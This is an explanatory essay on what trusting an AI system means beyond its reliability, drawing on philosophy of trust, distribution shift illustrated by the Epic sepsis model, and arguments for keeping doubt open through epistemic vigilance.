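# Trust in AI systems and why it takes more than reliability

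## What separates trusting a system from relying on it?

Philosophers, psychologists and researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) ask what it means to trust an artificial intelligence (AI) system, when such a system deserves trust, and how people come to trust one. These questions have become practical because, as Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) observe in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, AI now assists with tasks that only people used to do, and sometimes takes them over. Much of the disagreement goes back to a distinction older than AI, between trusting a thing and merely relying on it.

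A person can rely on a system without trusting it. Suppose a traveller has a train to catch at six in the morning, and the only alarm in her rented room is an old clock. She sets it and goes to bed, then wakes at two and again at four to check that the hands are still moving. She relies on the clock, since her plan for the morning depends on it ringing, but she does not trust it. It may well have rung on time every day for ten years, but she has no way of knowing that.

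Four terms help to describe her situation. *Reliability* is how often a system performs its function correctly under stated conditions. It is a property of the clock and doesn't depend on whether anyone worries about it. Ferrario (2025) notes in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that engineers usually model reliability as the probability that a system will work without failure over some period. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, use a somewhat stricter definition adapted from the epistemologist Alvin Goldman, in which a reliable thing succeeds in actual situations and would also succeed in relevant situations that never came up.

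*Reliance* is acting on a system's output, or leaving a task to it, whatever one's attitude towards it. Ferrario uses a version from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, in which relying on a person, an artefact or a natural process to do something means acting on the supposition that it will do it. Sailors rely on the tide in this sense. Supposing is weaker than believing, so the traveller can rely on a clock she doubts.

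*Trust* is an attitude of counting on something while vulnerable to its failure, though accounts differ on what else it involves. *Trustworthiness* consists of the properties of a system, and of the people who run it, that make it deserve trust. A traveller may not trust the alarm clock in a rented room even though it deserves trust, and the next guest may trust the same clock on the night its spring breaks. If the landlord knew the spring was worn and said nothing, the clock did not deserve trust even though it had worked perfectly until that night.

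### What trust adds to reliance

Most philosophers hold that trust is reliance "plus some extra factor", but they have disagreed for forty years about what that factor is. The phrase is Katherine Hawley's, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry takes it as its starting point.

The philosopher Annette Baier, who shaped the modern debate, pointed out in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that people often keep relying on others after they have stopped trusting them. Her example is a local shop where someone has poisoned food on the shelves. The customers may have no other shop, so they keep buying, but now they rely on the new security guards and on the poisoner's fear of them. They no longer rely on other people's good will, which Baier proposes is what trust adds to reliance. She defines trust, as a first approximation, as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not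 expected ill will".

She tells the two apart by how it makes sense to react when things go wrong. Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because they had never depended on his good will. A friend who repeats a secret does betray the person who confided it. By this test, the traveller could not have trusted her clock even if she had slept all night. If it stops and she misses her train, she might feel betrayed by the landlord, but she can only be disappointed in the clock.

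Baier adds that trusting someone usually means giving them some discretion over how to look after what we entrust to them, within limits that both sides understand. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple to improve it oversteps those limits and acts in an untrustworthy way, even if she means well.

The idea that good will separates trust from reliance has not held up well against the objections collected in the *Trust* entry. Good will seems unnecessary, because people trust strangers without supposing that strangers wish them well. It also seems insufficient, because a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting the victim. And people sometimes find another person's trust unwelcome. They can hardly be objecting to being thought well of, so they must be objecting to being counted on.

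The philosopher Karen Jones built her account on this last point. In 1996 she kept good will but added an expectation that the trusted person will be favourably moved by the thought that someone is counting on her. She later dropped good will because, she argued, a definition of it broad enough to cover every case would mean only that some positive motive was present. That left responsiveness, which means that a trustworthy person treats the fact that someone is counting on her as a compelling reason to act, whether she then acts from love, duty or conscientiousness. This view requires the trusted person to know about the trust, which is a problem if, as Baier thought, people trust one another all the time without either side noticing.

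Hawley defines trust by commitment rather than motive. For her, trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. The commitment may be explicit or implicit, it may come with a job, and it may even be unwelcome. She imagines a partner who has come to rely on her to cook dinner every night. She has made no commitment to cook, so if she doesn't cook one evening, she hasn't betrayed him. The account also explains distrust better than good will does, since one can distrust a careless colleague who bears no ill will. But it faces counterexamples, such as Andrew Kirton's case of a navy veteran who was struggling in the water after his ship sank. Because the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats, he trusted his rescuers to ignore their duty to save the officers first. They saved the officers first, and he felt betrayed even though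 the rescuers had kept their commitment.

Philosophers have not settled on any of these proposals, and some have concluded that trust has several forms. But each proposal requires that the trusted party be able to wish someone well, respond to their dependence, or have commitments. A clock can do none of these things, but can an AI system?

### Whether anyone can trust an AI system

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that AI can be relied on but not trusted. He was criticising the 2019 guidelines on "trustworthy AI", in which a European Commission expert group called for trust in the technology itself as well as in the people and organisations behind it. A person who trusts has confidence in the other party, believes it competent, and is vulnerable to what it does. AI can meet all of these conditions. But accounts of trust that take motives or obligations seriously also require the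 other party to be capable of betrayal, and to act from good will or from a normative commitment to the relationship. Ryan argues that AI cannot meet these further requirements. A programmer can make a system imitate concern, but nothing matters to the system, so it cannot be moved by the thought that someone is counting on it. Nor can it properly be blamed when it goes wrong.

On a further account, the "rational" one, trust is simply a prediction that the other party will perform, and AI easily qualifies. Ryan replies that this describes reliance, not trust. He borrows an example from Nancy Potter in which a sexist employer treats the women on his staff well because he fears legal sanctions. They can predict his conduct, but they would still be wrong to call him trustworthy.

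Ryan limited his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, and regarded anything more general as speculative. Systems have become far more general since 2020, but that alone does not refute him, because he had already granted that AI can be competent. He argues that it lacks feeling and moral responsibility, and anyone who thinks newer systems have either would need a separate argument.

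Dorsch and Deroy also reject moral trust in machines. To trust someone morally, they say, is to expect them to do the right thing for the right reasons, and a machine cannot recognise a reason as right or wrong. Reliability is still a reason to trust, though other facts can defeat it. If I know that my cousin is reliable, I have a reason to let her collect me from the airport. If I also know that she is immoral, her reliability may become a reason to avoid her, since I can count on her to behave badly. They conclude that designers of decision-support systems should aim for reliability and tell users how reliable the systems are. In *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Al also rejects trust in AI, arguing that trust has a specific function that is absent between people and machines.

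*Intentional machines*, a defence of trust in medical AI, distinguishes the claim that we cannot trust AI, because the idea is confused, from the claim that we should not, because it is dangerous. Ryan holds the first, and he also thinks that talk of trustworthy AI does harm by drawing responsibility away from the people who build and use the systems. In *Before and beyond trust*, Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues make the practical objection that, in medicine, a focus on public trust is ineffective at best.

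One reply is that people who say they trust an AI system are really trusting someone behind it. Ryan accepts this. He says users of the auction site eBay rely on its algorithms, but they can trust the company or its employees to keep the site fair. *Making Trust Safe for AI?* (Viehoff, 2023) describes a different version, proposed by Philip Nickel. On Nickel's view, a doctor trusts the diagnostic system itself when she gives it discretion over something that matters and expects it to serve its proper purpose. If the system fails, its designer is to blame.

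The reply puts responsibility in the right place, but trusting an institution may not settle whether to accept a particular result. A doctor may trust the firm that sold her hospital the system and still not know whether to accept its reading of a scan. The firm may not know either, if its engineers have never seen patients like hers. Trust in an institution gives some reason to accept what its products deliver, but the strength of that reason depends on what the institution knows about the case at hand.

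Another reply is to redefine trust. In *Trust does not need to be human*, Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2020) object that the arguments against trusting medical AI assume that trust holds only between humans. They propose a thinner notion called "simple trust", in which a person trusts a system when she is willing to rely on it and plans to do so without seeking further information about what it can do. C. Thi Nguyen goes further, defining trust as an unquestioning attitude that people can have even toward ropes and the ground underfoot.

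Viehoff thinks the two camps really disagree, rather than just using one word for two things, because they sort the same cases differently. If Kant's neighbours stopped thinking about whether he would appear, then on the thin accounts they trusted him, while on Baier's they merely relied on him. Viehoff also argues, as critics of machine trust tend to overlook, that if a machine is the wrong sort of thing to trust, it is equally the wrong sort of thing to distrust, and people lose a way of objecting to it. Ryan could answer that people may still call the machine unreliable, but that seems too weak for some cases, such as a shopping assistant that works exactly as intended and steers its users towards whatever pays its owner best.

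Ferrario's article of December 2025 goes furthest in this direction, because he abandons the formula of reliance plus an extra factor. He treats trust as a quantity, and every case of reliance involves more or less of it. He illustrates this with Bob, a lung specialist who uses an AI system to decide whether X-rays show COVID-19. Bob and his colleagues all follow the system when it is right and their own judgement when it is wrong. But Bob also checks the system's documentation against the latest research, interrupts other doctors for second opinions, and has asked a data engineer to build him an interface for inspecting how the model is retrained. His trust counts as low because he gets the same results as everyone else with much more work. Trust rises as monitoring falls, but it can also rise with the user's confidence that the system will succeed. A hospital may impose the same checks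 on every doctor, and Bob could still come to trust the system more while carrying them out.

On this view, the traveller does trust her clock a little. The view makes trust measurable without assumptions about the inner life of machines. Awkwardly, it also implies that a doctor who stops checking a system because she is exhausted would, other things being equal, trust it more. Ferrario partly answers this by also asking that reliance be calibrated, meaning that a correct assessment of the system's actual capabilities should cause it. The tired doctor's trust would then be high but badly grounded. Ferrario concedes that philosophers who model all trust on trust between people will not be persuaded, and that nobody has yet tested the quantitative framework systematically.

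### The definition in human-factors research

Researchers who run experiments with operators and users have mostly worked without a settled philosophical account of trust. *Trust in Automation*, by John Lee and Katrina See (2004), provides one of the definitions they cite most often. It defines trust as an attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability.

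Lee and See's definition shares the element of vulnerability with Baier's account, but it leaves out almost everything else that she, Jones and Hawley argue about. The "agent" may be an autopilot with no motives or commitments, and it doesn't matter whether its failure would amount to a betrayal. The philosophers usually treat trust as a special kind of reliance, whereas Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, so an experimenter can ask people about their trust and observe their reliance. The two often diverge. Everett and colleagues cite studies in which people said they trusted an AI system and then did not use it. They also cite a cross-cultural preprint in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but changed their minds about as much in response to either.

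Everett and colleagues also point out that even if Ryan is right about the concept, people may still treat AI as something they can trust, and apparently they do. In another preprint, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". People's trust in AI also doesn't seem to depend on performance alone. Autonomous weapons might be more efficient than soldiers on the battlefield, yet people strongly distrust them, largely because they see the weapons as less moral.

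This kind of definition covers when trust is present but not when a system deserves it. The dispute over the word matters less to that second question than it first seems, because a remark Ryan quotes from the philosopher Onora O'Neill applies whichever word one prefers. She observes that we judge someone reliable by their past performance, but when we place trust in them we commit ourselves to relying on their future performance. If the clock had rung on time for ten years, the traveller would know a good deal about its past, but she needs it to ring tomorrow, in a cold room, with a spring that nobody has inspected. This leaves open what, besides a good record, would justify her in trusting it.

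## Why can a system with a good average record still not deserve trust?

The clock's ten good years were an average over whatever nights the room happened to have, and an accuracy figure for an AI system is the same sort of average. Suppose the cases that a system meets fall into several kinds. Write *w* for the share of cases that belong to one kind, and *a* for the system's accuracy on that kind. Its average accuracy *A* is then

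A = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

where the shares add up to 1. Someone who knows only *A* can't tell whether the system is equally good at everything, or very good at common cases and poor at rare ones. For the total number of errors the difference doesn't matter until the shares change.

A system's average accuracy can fall sharply when the mix of cases changes, even if the system itself does not. In an invented example, a system handles 1,000 cases a month. It gets 98% of the 900 usual cases right and 60% of the 100 unusual ones. That makes 18 errors on the usual cases and 40 on the unusual ones, or 58 in all, for an average accuracy of 94.2%. Then the mix changes to 500 usual and 500 unusual cases a month, while the system's accuracy on each kind stays the same. It now makes 10 errors on the usual cases and 200 on the unusual ones, or 210 in all, and its average accuracy drops to 79%.

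Statisticians call this *covariate shift*. The mix of inputs changes, but the correct answer for any given input stays the same. In *concept shift*, the correct answer for a given input changes. Suppose the split had stayed at 900 and 100, but a new rule changed the correct answer for 90 of the usual cases that the system used to get right. The system would keep giving the old answers, and its errors would rise from 58 to 148. Covariate shift and concept shift are both forms of distribution shift, a change between the cases on which a system was built or tested and those it now receives. (Writers on medicine tend to say "dataset shift".) Anyone who knows the accuracy on each kind of case can work out the new average after a covariate shift by putting the new shares into the formula. After a concept shift, the old accuracies no longer hold, and someone has to find out the right answers again.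 A kind of case that has never come up has a share of zero in the formula, so the record carries no information about it.

Now suppose people can query the system's answers on the unusual cases and catch 80% of the errors there. They correct 160 of the 200 errors, which leaves 40. Adding the 10 errors on usual cases brings the total to 50, fewer than the 58 the system made before anything changed, when nobody was querying it.

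This calculation makes the reviewers look better than they are, because it leaves out their workload and their mistakes. They have to look at 500 cases, about three for every error they catch. They will also overturn some right answers. The system gets 300 of the unusual cases right, and if the reviewers wrongly overturn one in ten of those, they add 30 errors and bring the total to 80. If they overturn more than about 53%, they add more errors than they remove. The example also assumes that people know which cases are unusual. If they recognise only half of them, 130 errors remain even if they never overturn a right answer. Reviewing every case wouldn't help either. The 500 usual cases contain only 10 errors, so reviewers who wrongly overturn one in ten right answers would catch 8 errors there and add 49.

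### The Epic sepsis model

A well-documented case from hospitals in the United States shows how an average can hide problems. Doctors try to catch sepsis, a severe inflammatory response to infection that damages the organs, early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a medical records software company, released a model that gives each patient a new sepsis risk score every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the score passes a threshold. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic developed and validated the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

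Researchers usually grade a sepsis prediction model by the "area under the curve", or AUC. This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic reported values between 0.76 and 0.83 for its model. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's hospital from December 2018 to October 2019 and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the model flagged 18% of all hospitalizations but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, or 67%.

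Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic and his team measured the model's accuracy differently. Epic counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and billing practices vary. It also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh's team used a definition closer to the official American ones and left out scores from after a clinician had acted. He says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition isn't the one that matters to a hospital or a patient. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports a later evaluation in which the model did no better than a coin toss when researchers used only data from before patients with sepsis had received tests or treatment.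 Part of the model's good record may therefore have come from doctors who already suspected sepsis and had begun to act on it, rather than from the early warning that hospitals bought it for.

All of these data predate the pandemic or are unrelated to it. The case became a standard illustration of distribution shift because of what happened in April 2020. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, reports that the Michigan hospital had to deactivate the model that month because it was producing spurious alerts. The letter attributes this to changes in the patients that came with COVID-19, which it says altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. In the terms used above, it describes both a covariate shift, because the patient population changed, and a concept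 shift, because the link between fever and bacterial sepsis changed.

The evidence for that diagnosis is weaker than its fame suggests. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts before and after each hospital's first COVID-19 case. Three weeks after that case, the hospitals had 35% fewer patients than three weeks before it, yet the model produced 43% more alerts a day. The proportion of patients who triggered alerts rose from 9% to 21%. But the researchers did not measure whether the alerts were right. They note that hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which alone could explain the higher proportion. The counts therefore show that the burden on nurses rose sharply, but not how much the model's accuracy fell. The model had also performed poorly at Michigan before the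 pandemic, so it is an awkward example of a shift causing a good system to fail.

Most shifts are more ordinary than a pandemic, and Finlayson and colleagues list many of them. A model for predicting hip fractures depended on which scanner and technician had produced the X-ray. A hospital may switch to a new set of diagnostic codes, or merge with rural practices whose patients differ from its own. Surgeons' ink marks on the skin affect programs that classify moles. When a celebrity announces a diagnosis, people with few or no symptoms come in to be tested for it.

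The original Epic model is now largely of historical interest, though it is still in use. After its pause, Michigan used the model for alerts again until it adopted a second version, which Epic had released in 2022. This version uses a different statistical method, and Epic can tune it to each hospital's past patients. According to Epic, 95 organisations used the new version in August 2025 and more than 100 still used the old one. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems and found AUCs for the new version from 0.82 at Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland. These results agree well with Epic's own figures this time. The old version, which ran silently alongside the new one, scored between 0.65 and 0.84.

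The updated model is clearly better, but its performance still depends on where it runs. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one of the four systems would have to set the alert at a score of 14 and another at 37, so a hospital that used another's threshold might get very different results. At those settings, between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis. The model did worse at the two large academic centres, where patients had more complicated illnesses and more often developed sepsis after admission. The data come from the months just after each site switched versions, so they can't show how well the model will perform over time. But the differences between sites show that an average from elsewhere is weak evidence of how well a model will work for a hospital's own patients, even if the model was tuned to that hospital.

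### Which cases fix "the" reliability?

Even for a single group of patients, a model may have no one true reliability figure that people could have quoted or that better research could find. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the new Epic model on 31,951 hospitalizations near Boston. They first graded it by patient, the common method. For patients who developed sepsis, they used the highest score in the eight hours beforehand, and for everyone else, the highest score of the whole stay. The AUC was 0.86. When they instead graded each hourly prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62. It fell to 0.53 when they also assumed that staff would mute the alarm for eight hours after each alert, as many hospitals do.

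The model's AUC also varied by age. When graded by patient, it was 0.86 for people between 34 and 69 but 0.75 for those over 69, who were also the most likely to have sepsis. Tuttle and colleagues think that grading by patient makes the model look better than it is, though they acknowledge that grading by prediction also depends on choices, such as the length of the window. Their hour-by-hour figure is also lower than those from some other hospitals, perhaps partly because they tested a version that had not been tuned to local patients. Even so, a doctor who asks how reliable the model is could get several different but accurate answers from the same data.

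Philosophers know a general form of this difficulty. *Process reliabilism* holds that a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a process that reliably leads to true beliefs. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, ask which process that is. Smith looks out of her window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree, and believes that there is a maple nearby. Her belief is plainly justified. But the particular chain of events in her eyes and brain happens only once, so it has no success rate. Only *types* of process have one, and the chain belongs to many types, including seeing, identifying a tree by the shape of its leaves, and identifying a tree through a solid obstruction (the window pane). These types differ widely in reliability. Until reliabilists can say which type counts, they can't use their theory to determine whether Smith's belief, or anyone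 else's, is justified.

Conee and Feldman think that a solution must be principled, so that nobody can choose the type case by case to get the answer they want, and that it must give plausible verdicts without relying on some other standard, such as whether the evidence was good. They reject types drawn from common sense, science and context, and call the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak". Their opponents have kept proposing solutions, and some philosophers reply that every plausible theory of justification faces a version of the problem. If so, the problem is not a reason to reject reliabilism in particular. But that doesn't help the doctor, who still has to decide whether her patient counts as an inpatient, an inpatient over 69, or an inpatient over 69 in the first month of a pandemic.

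Even after the type of process is fixed, we still have to choose the situations in which to judge its reliability. Conee and Feldman borrow the philosopher William Alston's definition, under which a process is reliable if it would yield mostly truths over a wide range of "situations of the sort we typically encounter". Distribution shift changes what we typically encounter, so a process that was reliable by this definition in February may be unreliable in April, even though nothing inside it has changed.

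Reliabilism matters for AI because it offers an attractive way to justify relying on systems that nobody fully understands. Durán and Formanek developed the idea for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2019). Their *computational reliabilism* holds that researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results when it is a reliable process, one that yields trustworthy results most of the time, whether or not they understand how it works. Later work extends this to machine learning. The theory is appealing because, as *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) points out, if a model is over 90% accurate, a person who believes its outputs has over a 90% chance of being right. But even advocates of the theory advise against inferring that chance directly from the model's accuracy.

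In *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, Durán and Pozzi (2025) advise against trusting a system just because it has a good average record, since they don't equate reliability with a score. They list three kinds of evidence for reliability: technical performance, including how the developers gathered the data and tested the system; whether the system draws on sound science; and whether its outputs have survived debate among people competent to judge them. They discuss a neural network that reportedly picked out criminals from photographs of their faces with 95% accuracy. They grant that one might call it reliable based on that figure, but hold that no judge could trust its outputs.

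Durán's further reply to the worry about averages is probably the best one available to a reliabilist. In *Beyond transparency* (2025), he argues that reliability is a propensity to give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, not merely a track record. As in Dorsch and Deroy's stricter definition, that range can include cases that never came up. On this view, a model that fails on a different group of patients never had the wider propensity people credited it with.

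This seems right as an account of what reliability is, but it helps the user less, because she can't observe a propensity and has to infer it from a record, from tests and from what she knows of the mechanism. The inference is weakest for conditions that none of these covered. Someone must also choose the "appropriate range of cases", which brings the generality problem back. Durán and Pozzi acknowledge that people seldom have all the relevant evidence about a system, so they can give too much weight to the few indicators they have, a problem the two call "the tyranny of the few". They also acknowledge that a system that misclassifies one cancer patient as healthy still counts as reliable overall, which leaves it unclear whether his doctors may go on relying on it as before.

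Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, adds that computational reliabilism fails to guide doctors when they most need it, which is when they disagree with a system. The theory seems to recommend deferring to whichever is more reliable. But the system may do better across the whole population while the doctor does better in her own town or with a particular disease, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer one level of comparison to another.

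A computational reliabilist can accept much of this. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), which works within the theory, agrees with Dorsch and Deroy that other facts can defeat the reasons that reliability gives. News that the patients have changed would presumably do so. On this view, a good record justifies some reliance, but only while nothing defeats that justification, and someone has to be able to find out if something does.

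### Measuring reliability for each condition

The most practical answer to these worries is to report accuracy separately for different kinds of cases. In the invented example, a developer could publish both the 98% for usual cases and the 60% for unusual ones. A user who saw that half her cases were now unusual could then predict an average of 79% before the errors occurred, and could check the unusual answers. For hospitals, Finlayson and colleagues similarly suggest running a model at a new site before clinicians see its output, tracking its accuracy for different groups of patients, and using separate models for different seasons if necessary.

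This approach has theoretical support. Any patient belongs to many groups with different rates of disease, and it is unclear which rate gives her own probability. Statisticians call this the *reference class problem*, their version of the generality problem. Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* that purely statistical tools can't solve the problem when estimating one person's probability, but can efficiently minimise it when making predictions about many people at once. That should be good enough for a hospital that wants to know how a model will do across thousands of patients. Where conditions are few and stable and the data are plentiful, a table of measured accuracies may be nearly all a user needs.

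However, the data quickly become too sparse for a precise estimate. If a system has met 100 unusual cases and got 60 right, its true accuracy on such cases could reasonably be anywhere from about 50% to 70%. After the change in the example, it could therefore make anywhere from 150 to 250 errors a month on the unusual cases. With only ten cases and six right answers, the range runs from about 30% to over 80%. Dividing cases by more conditions leaves even fewer in each group. Ten yes-or-no facts about a patient define 1,024 combinations, so 1,000 past cases average less than one per combination. Developers have to pool combinations that they think are alike, and they may pool some that aren't.

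The usual response to a shift is to retrain the system on recent cases, but this makes its past record harder to interpret. Hatherley imagines a doctor who enters the same findings for two similar patients, one before an update and one after, and gets two different diagnoses. The newer diagnosis isn't necessarily better, since even small changes to the training data can alter a model's behaviour dramatically, and extra data can sometimes lower its accuracy. If two hospitals update their copies separately, the copies can also start to give different answers for the same case. Hatherley uses the term *update opacity* for users' inability to see how or why an update has changed a system. The record may therefore belong to an earlier version, and people's sense of when to rely on the system may also be out of date.

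More data can't help with conditions that nobody foresaw. No hospital could have measured in 2019 how well a sepsis alert would work for patients with COVID-19. Finlayson and colleagues give the earlier example of Google Flu Trends, which failed to capture the swine flu epidemic. A careful developer can sensibly tell people not to rely on a system outside the conditions in which it has been measured, but people can follow that rule only if they notice that they have left those conditions. This may be fairly easy when the inputs look strange, but it is much harder when the inputs look ordinary and their meaning has changed. For example, the chart of a feverish patient in April 2020 could look much like one from the year before.

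A shift can still leave signs that people can notice without knowing the right answers. At the 24 hospitals, the proportion of patients who set off an alert more than doubled within weeks, which anyone could have counted. The increase alone didn't show whether the alerts were mistaken or the patients were sicker, but it was a reason to look. At Michigan, nurses reported that there were too many alerts, and the hospital paused the model between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. The hospital hadn't measured the model's accuracy under the new conditions, but its staff were still paying attention to whether the alerts made sense. People who trust a system completely might have stopped doing that.

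## If trust means no longer asking, how can it depend on being able to ask?

In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, C. Thi Nguyen describes a form of trust that consists largely in no longer paying attention. He defines trusting X to do P as having an attitude of not questioning that X will do P. Someone who trusts her calendar app goes to the appointments it shows without wondering whether they are right. Nguyen offers this as another form of trust, not a replacement for the accounts of Baier, Jones and Hawley. He thinks it is often mixed with the forms they describe, and that it is the form people have towards objects.

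One of Nguyen's main examples is a climbing rope. A beginner may know that modern ropes don't break in ordinary use, yet halfway up a wall, while relying on the rope to save her life, she keeps worrying about it. Arno Ilgner, who trains climbers, has them climb a little above their last anchor and jump off repeatedly until they are bored, then do the same from higher up. Eventually they stop thinking about the rope and can think about the climb. The beginner had good reasons to trust the rope all along, but on Nguyen's view she comes to trust it only when she no longer has to go over those reasons.

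Nguyen models this form of trust on Richard Holton's account of resolutions. Someone who has decided to eat at a certain restaurant doesn't usually reconsider whenever her appetite shifts a little, though she would if the restaurant caught fire. If she makes a resolution, she forms an intention to do something and a second intention not to let anything deflect the first. Trust likewise has two tiers: a disposition to accept at once that X will do P, and a disposition to deflect questions about whether to keep accepting it. Nguyen is confident that this form of trust exists but much less confident about these details.

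The second tier separates trust from simply not thinking about something. A walker on a hiking path may not consider her footing for a while, but she will start as soon as the path gets bumpy. Nguyen, following Hawley, calls this neutral state "non-trust". On a pavement, she would ignore one uneven slab because she trusts the pavement. If she were walking on ice, she would distrust it and question every step. So a person who trusts something resists doubting it, at least a little.

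Nguyen thinks people need this resistance because they can't attend to everything. He and his spouse keep a shared shopping list on their phones, and whoever is in the shop buys what is on it. If he stopped to ask who had added each item and whether it was a mistake, the list would save him little effort. People rely on memory in much the same way, because nobody can follow a long chain of reasoning without accepting earlier conclusions whose evidence is no longer in mind. Nobody could check everything that doctors and scientists tell them, either.

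We can still question what we trust in this way, but it takes a stronger reason than would normally count against a belief. Suppose I trust a friend on all film trivia and find good evidence that he is wrong about one cast list. I can question him on that film and still accept what he says about other films. We can also question something in general while trusting it in particular cases. Nguyen imagines Esi, a researcher who studies how memory fails and admits that her own is fallible. As long as she doesn't question what she remembers having for breakfast, she still trusts her memory.

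Trust saves people attention but also makes them vulnerable, and Nguyen thinks it can't do one without the other because both come from removing checks. He compares trust to opening a border. When people accept what they receive from one another without examining it, they work together more efficiently, but mistakes also spread more easily. Complex technology adds to the danger because it can change without its users knowing. Google Search, for example, is made of modules that thousands of researchers and institutions build and constantly revise, and these revisions could change how it guides a user's attention. Nguyen calls people "technologically gullible" if they let any new technology into their lives in this way without thinking about what they are letting in.

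That warning is mainly about adopting technology too readily. But a careful person can adopt a system for good reasons and still miss a later change in the system or the world around it, because by then, on Nguyen's account, she has stopped questioning it.

### An argument for keeping the question open

The following argument about what would justify trust in that situation combines points from several writers, none of whom makes the whole argument.

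1. Trust saves attention by ending case-by-case checks. This is Nguyen's account.
2. A person is justified in ending the checks only while her grounds for doing so hold. Nguyen's climbers accept this when they ask whether an old rope, after all its use and abuse, still deserves their trust. Reliabilists accept something similar when they allow that new facts can defeat a reason for reliance.
3. A past record is a ground only for conditions similar to those in which the system earned it. Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, draw the same line when they say that people may appropriately trust a system with the tasks it was trained for and distrust it beyond them.
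4. Someone who has stopped checking is badly placed to notice a change. This follows from the second tier of Nguyen's account, since she deflects the small doubts that might have alerted her.
5. So trust is justified only if something would reopen the question in time, and someone could then act on the doubt.
6. Where people punish or ignore doubt, that condition fails, however good the record.

Strictly speaking, the fifth step needs the further premise that, while the trust lasts, conditions are likely enough to change, and errors serious enough, to matter. A climber who inspects her rope in the morning can probably forget about it until evening, but a hospital that tests a system once and then uses it for years has more reason to keep checking.

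Suppose there is a 2% chance each month that conditions change enough to make a system's past record a poor guide to its performance. The chance that they haven't changed that much is 0.98¹², or about 78%, after a year and about 48% after three years. A user who would never hear of such a change should therefore become less confident every month, even if she has noticed nothing wrong.

Now suppose that if conditions had changed during the year, someone would have warned her with probability *d*, and that nobody gives false warnings. If she has heard nothing by the end of the year, the probability that conditions are still the same is

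0.78 / (0.78 + 0.22 × (1 − d))

If *d* is 0.9, this comes to 97%, so she can reasonably stop worrying. If *d* is 0.1, because the staff who would have warned her are afraid to speak, it comes to only 80%, which is barely better than having no information. The absence of complaints is therefore good evidence only if people would have complained had the system stopped working.

Being able to act on a doubt also matters because a nurse might learn that a system has begun to fail and still have to follow it, like the customers of Baier's poisoned shop. Her beliefs would be accurate, but she would have no more reason to leave her patients to the system than if she had learned nothing.

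### Would constant questioning abolish trust?

*Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI* describes a problem with tools that advise people on decisions and explain their advice. The explanations do little good unless people monitor and reflect on them, but people who trust a tool are disposed to put its reliability out of mind. Doing both requires incompatible attitudes. If the argument above required every user to keep checking, users would be no better off than the traveller who keeps waking to look at her clock.

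Someone can stop asking questions and still be able to ask them, just as a parent can sleep soundly and still wake when the baby cries. *Caveat Usor* ("let the user beware"), which builds on Nguyen's account, describes a similar attitude towards AI. A user should be disposed to temporarily suspend her unquestioning attitude when certain signs of malfunction or unreliability appear. She needn't search for those signs, and actively doing so would be incompatible with trust.

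This disposition is called *epistemic vigilance*, a term that *Caveat Usor* takes from research on human communication. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) claim in *Epistemic vigilance* that humans have cognitive mechanisms that keep communication worthwhile despite the risk that others will misinform them, by accident or on purpose. They write that whether it is worth being vigilant about other people's competence depends on how much effort the vigilance takes and how reliable it is. They regard dishonesty as the bigger problem, because people's interests seldom coincide exactly and it sometimes suits a speaker to deceive.

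This makes it doubtful that the same mechanisms would work well with AI. A system can be badly wrong without anyone intending to deceive, and its errors may show none of the signs that give a liar away. Paaßen and colleagues think mechanisms for detecting human dishonesty are unlikely to play a major role here. Similarly, the parent wakes because babies cry loudly, and sleeping lightly would not help if a baby fell ill silently.

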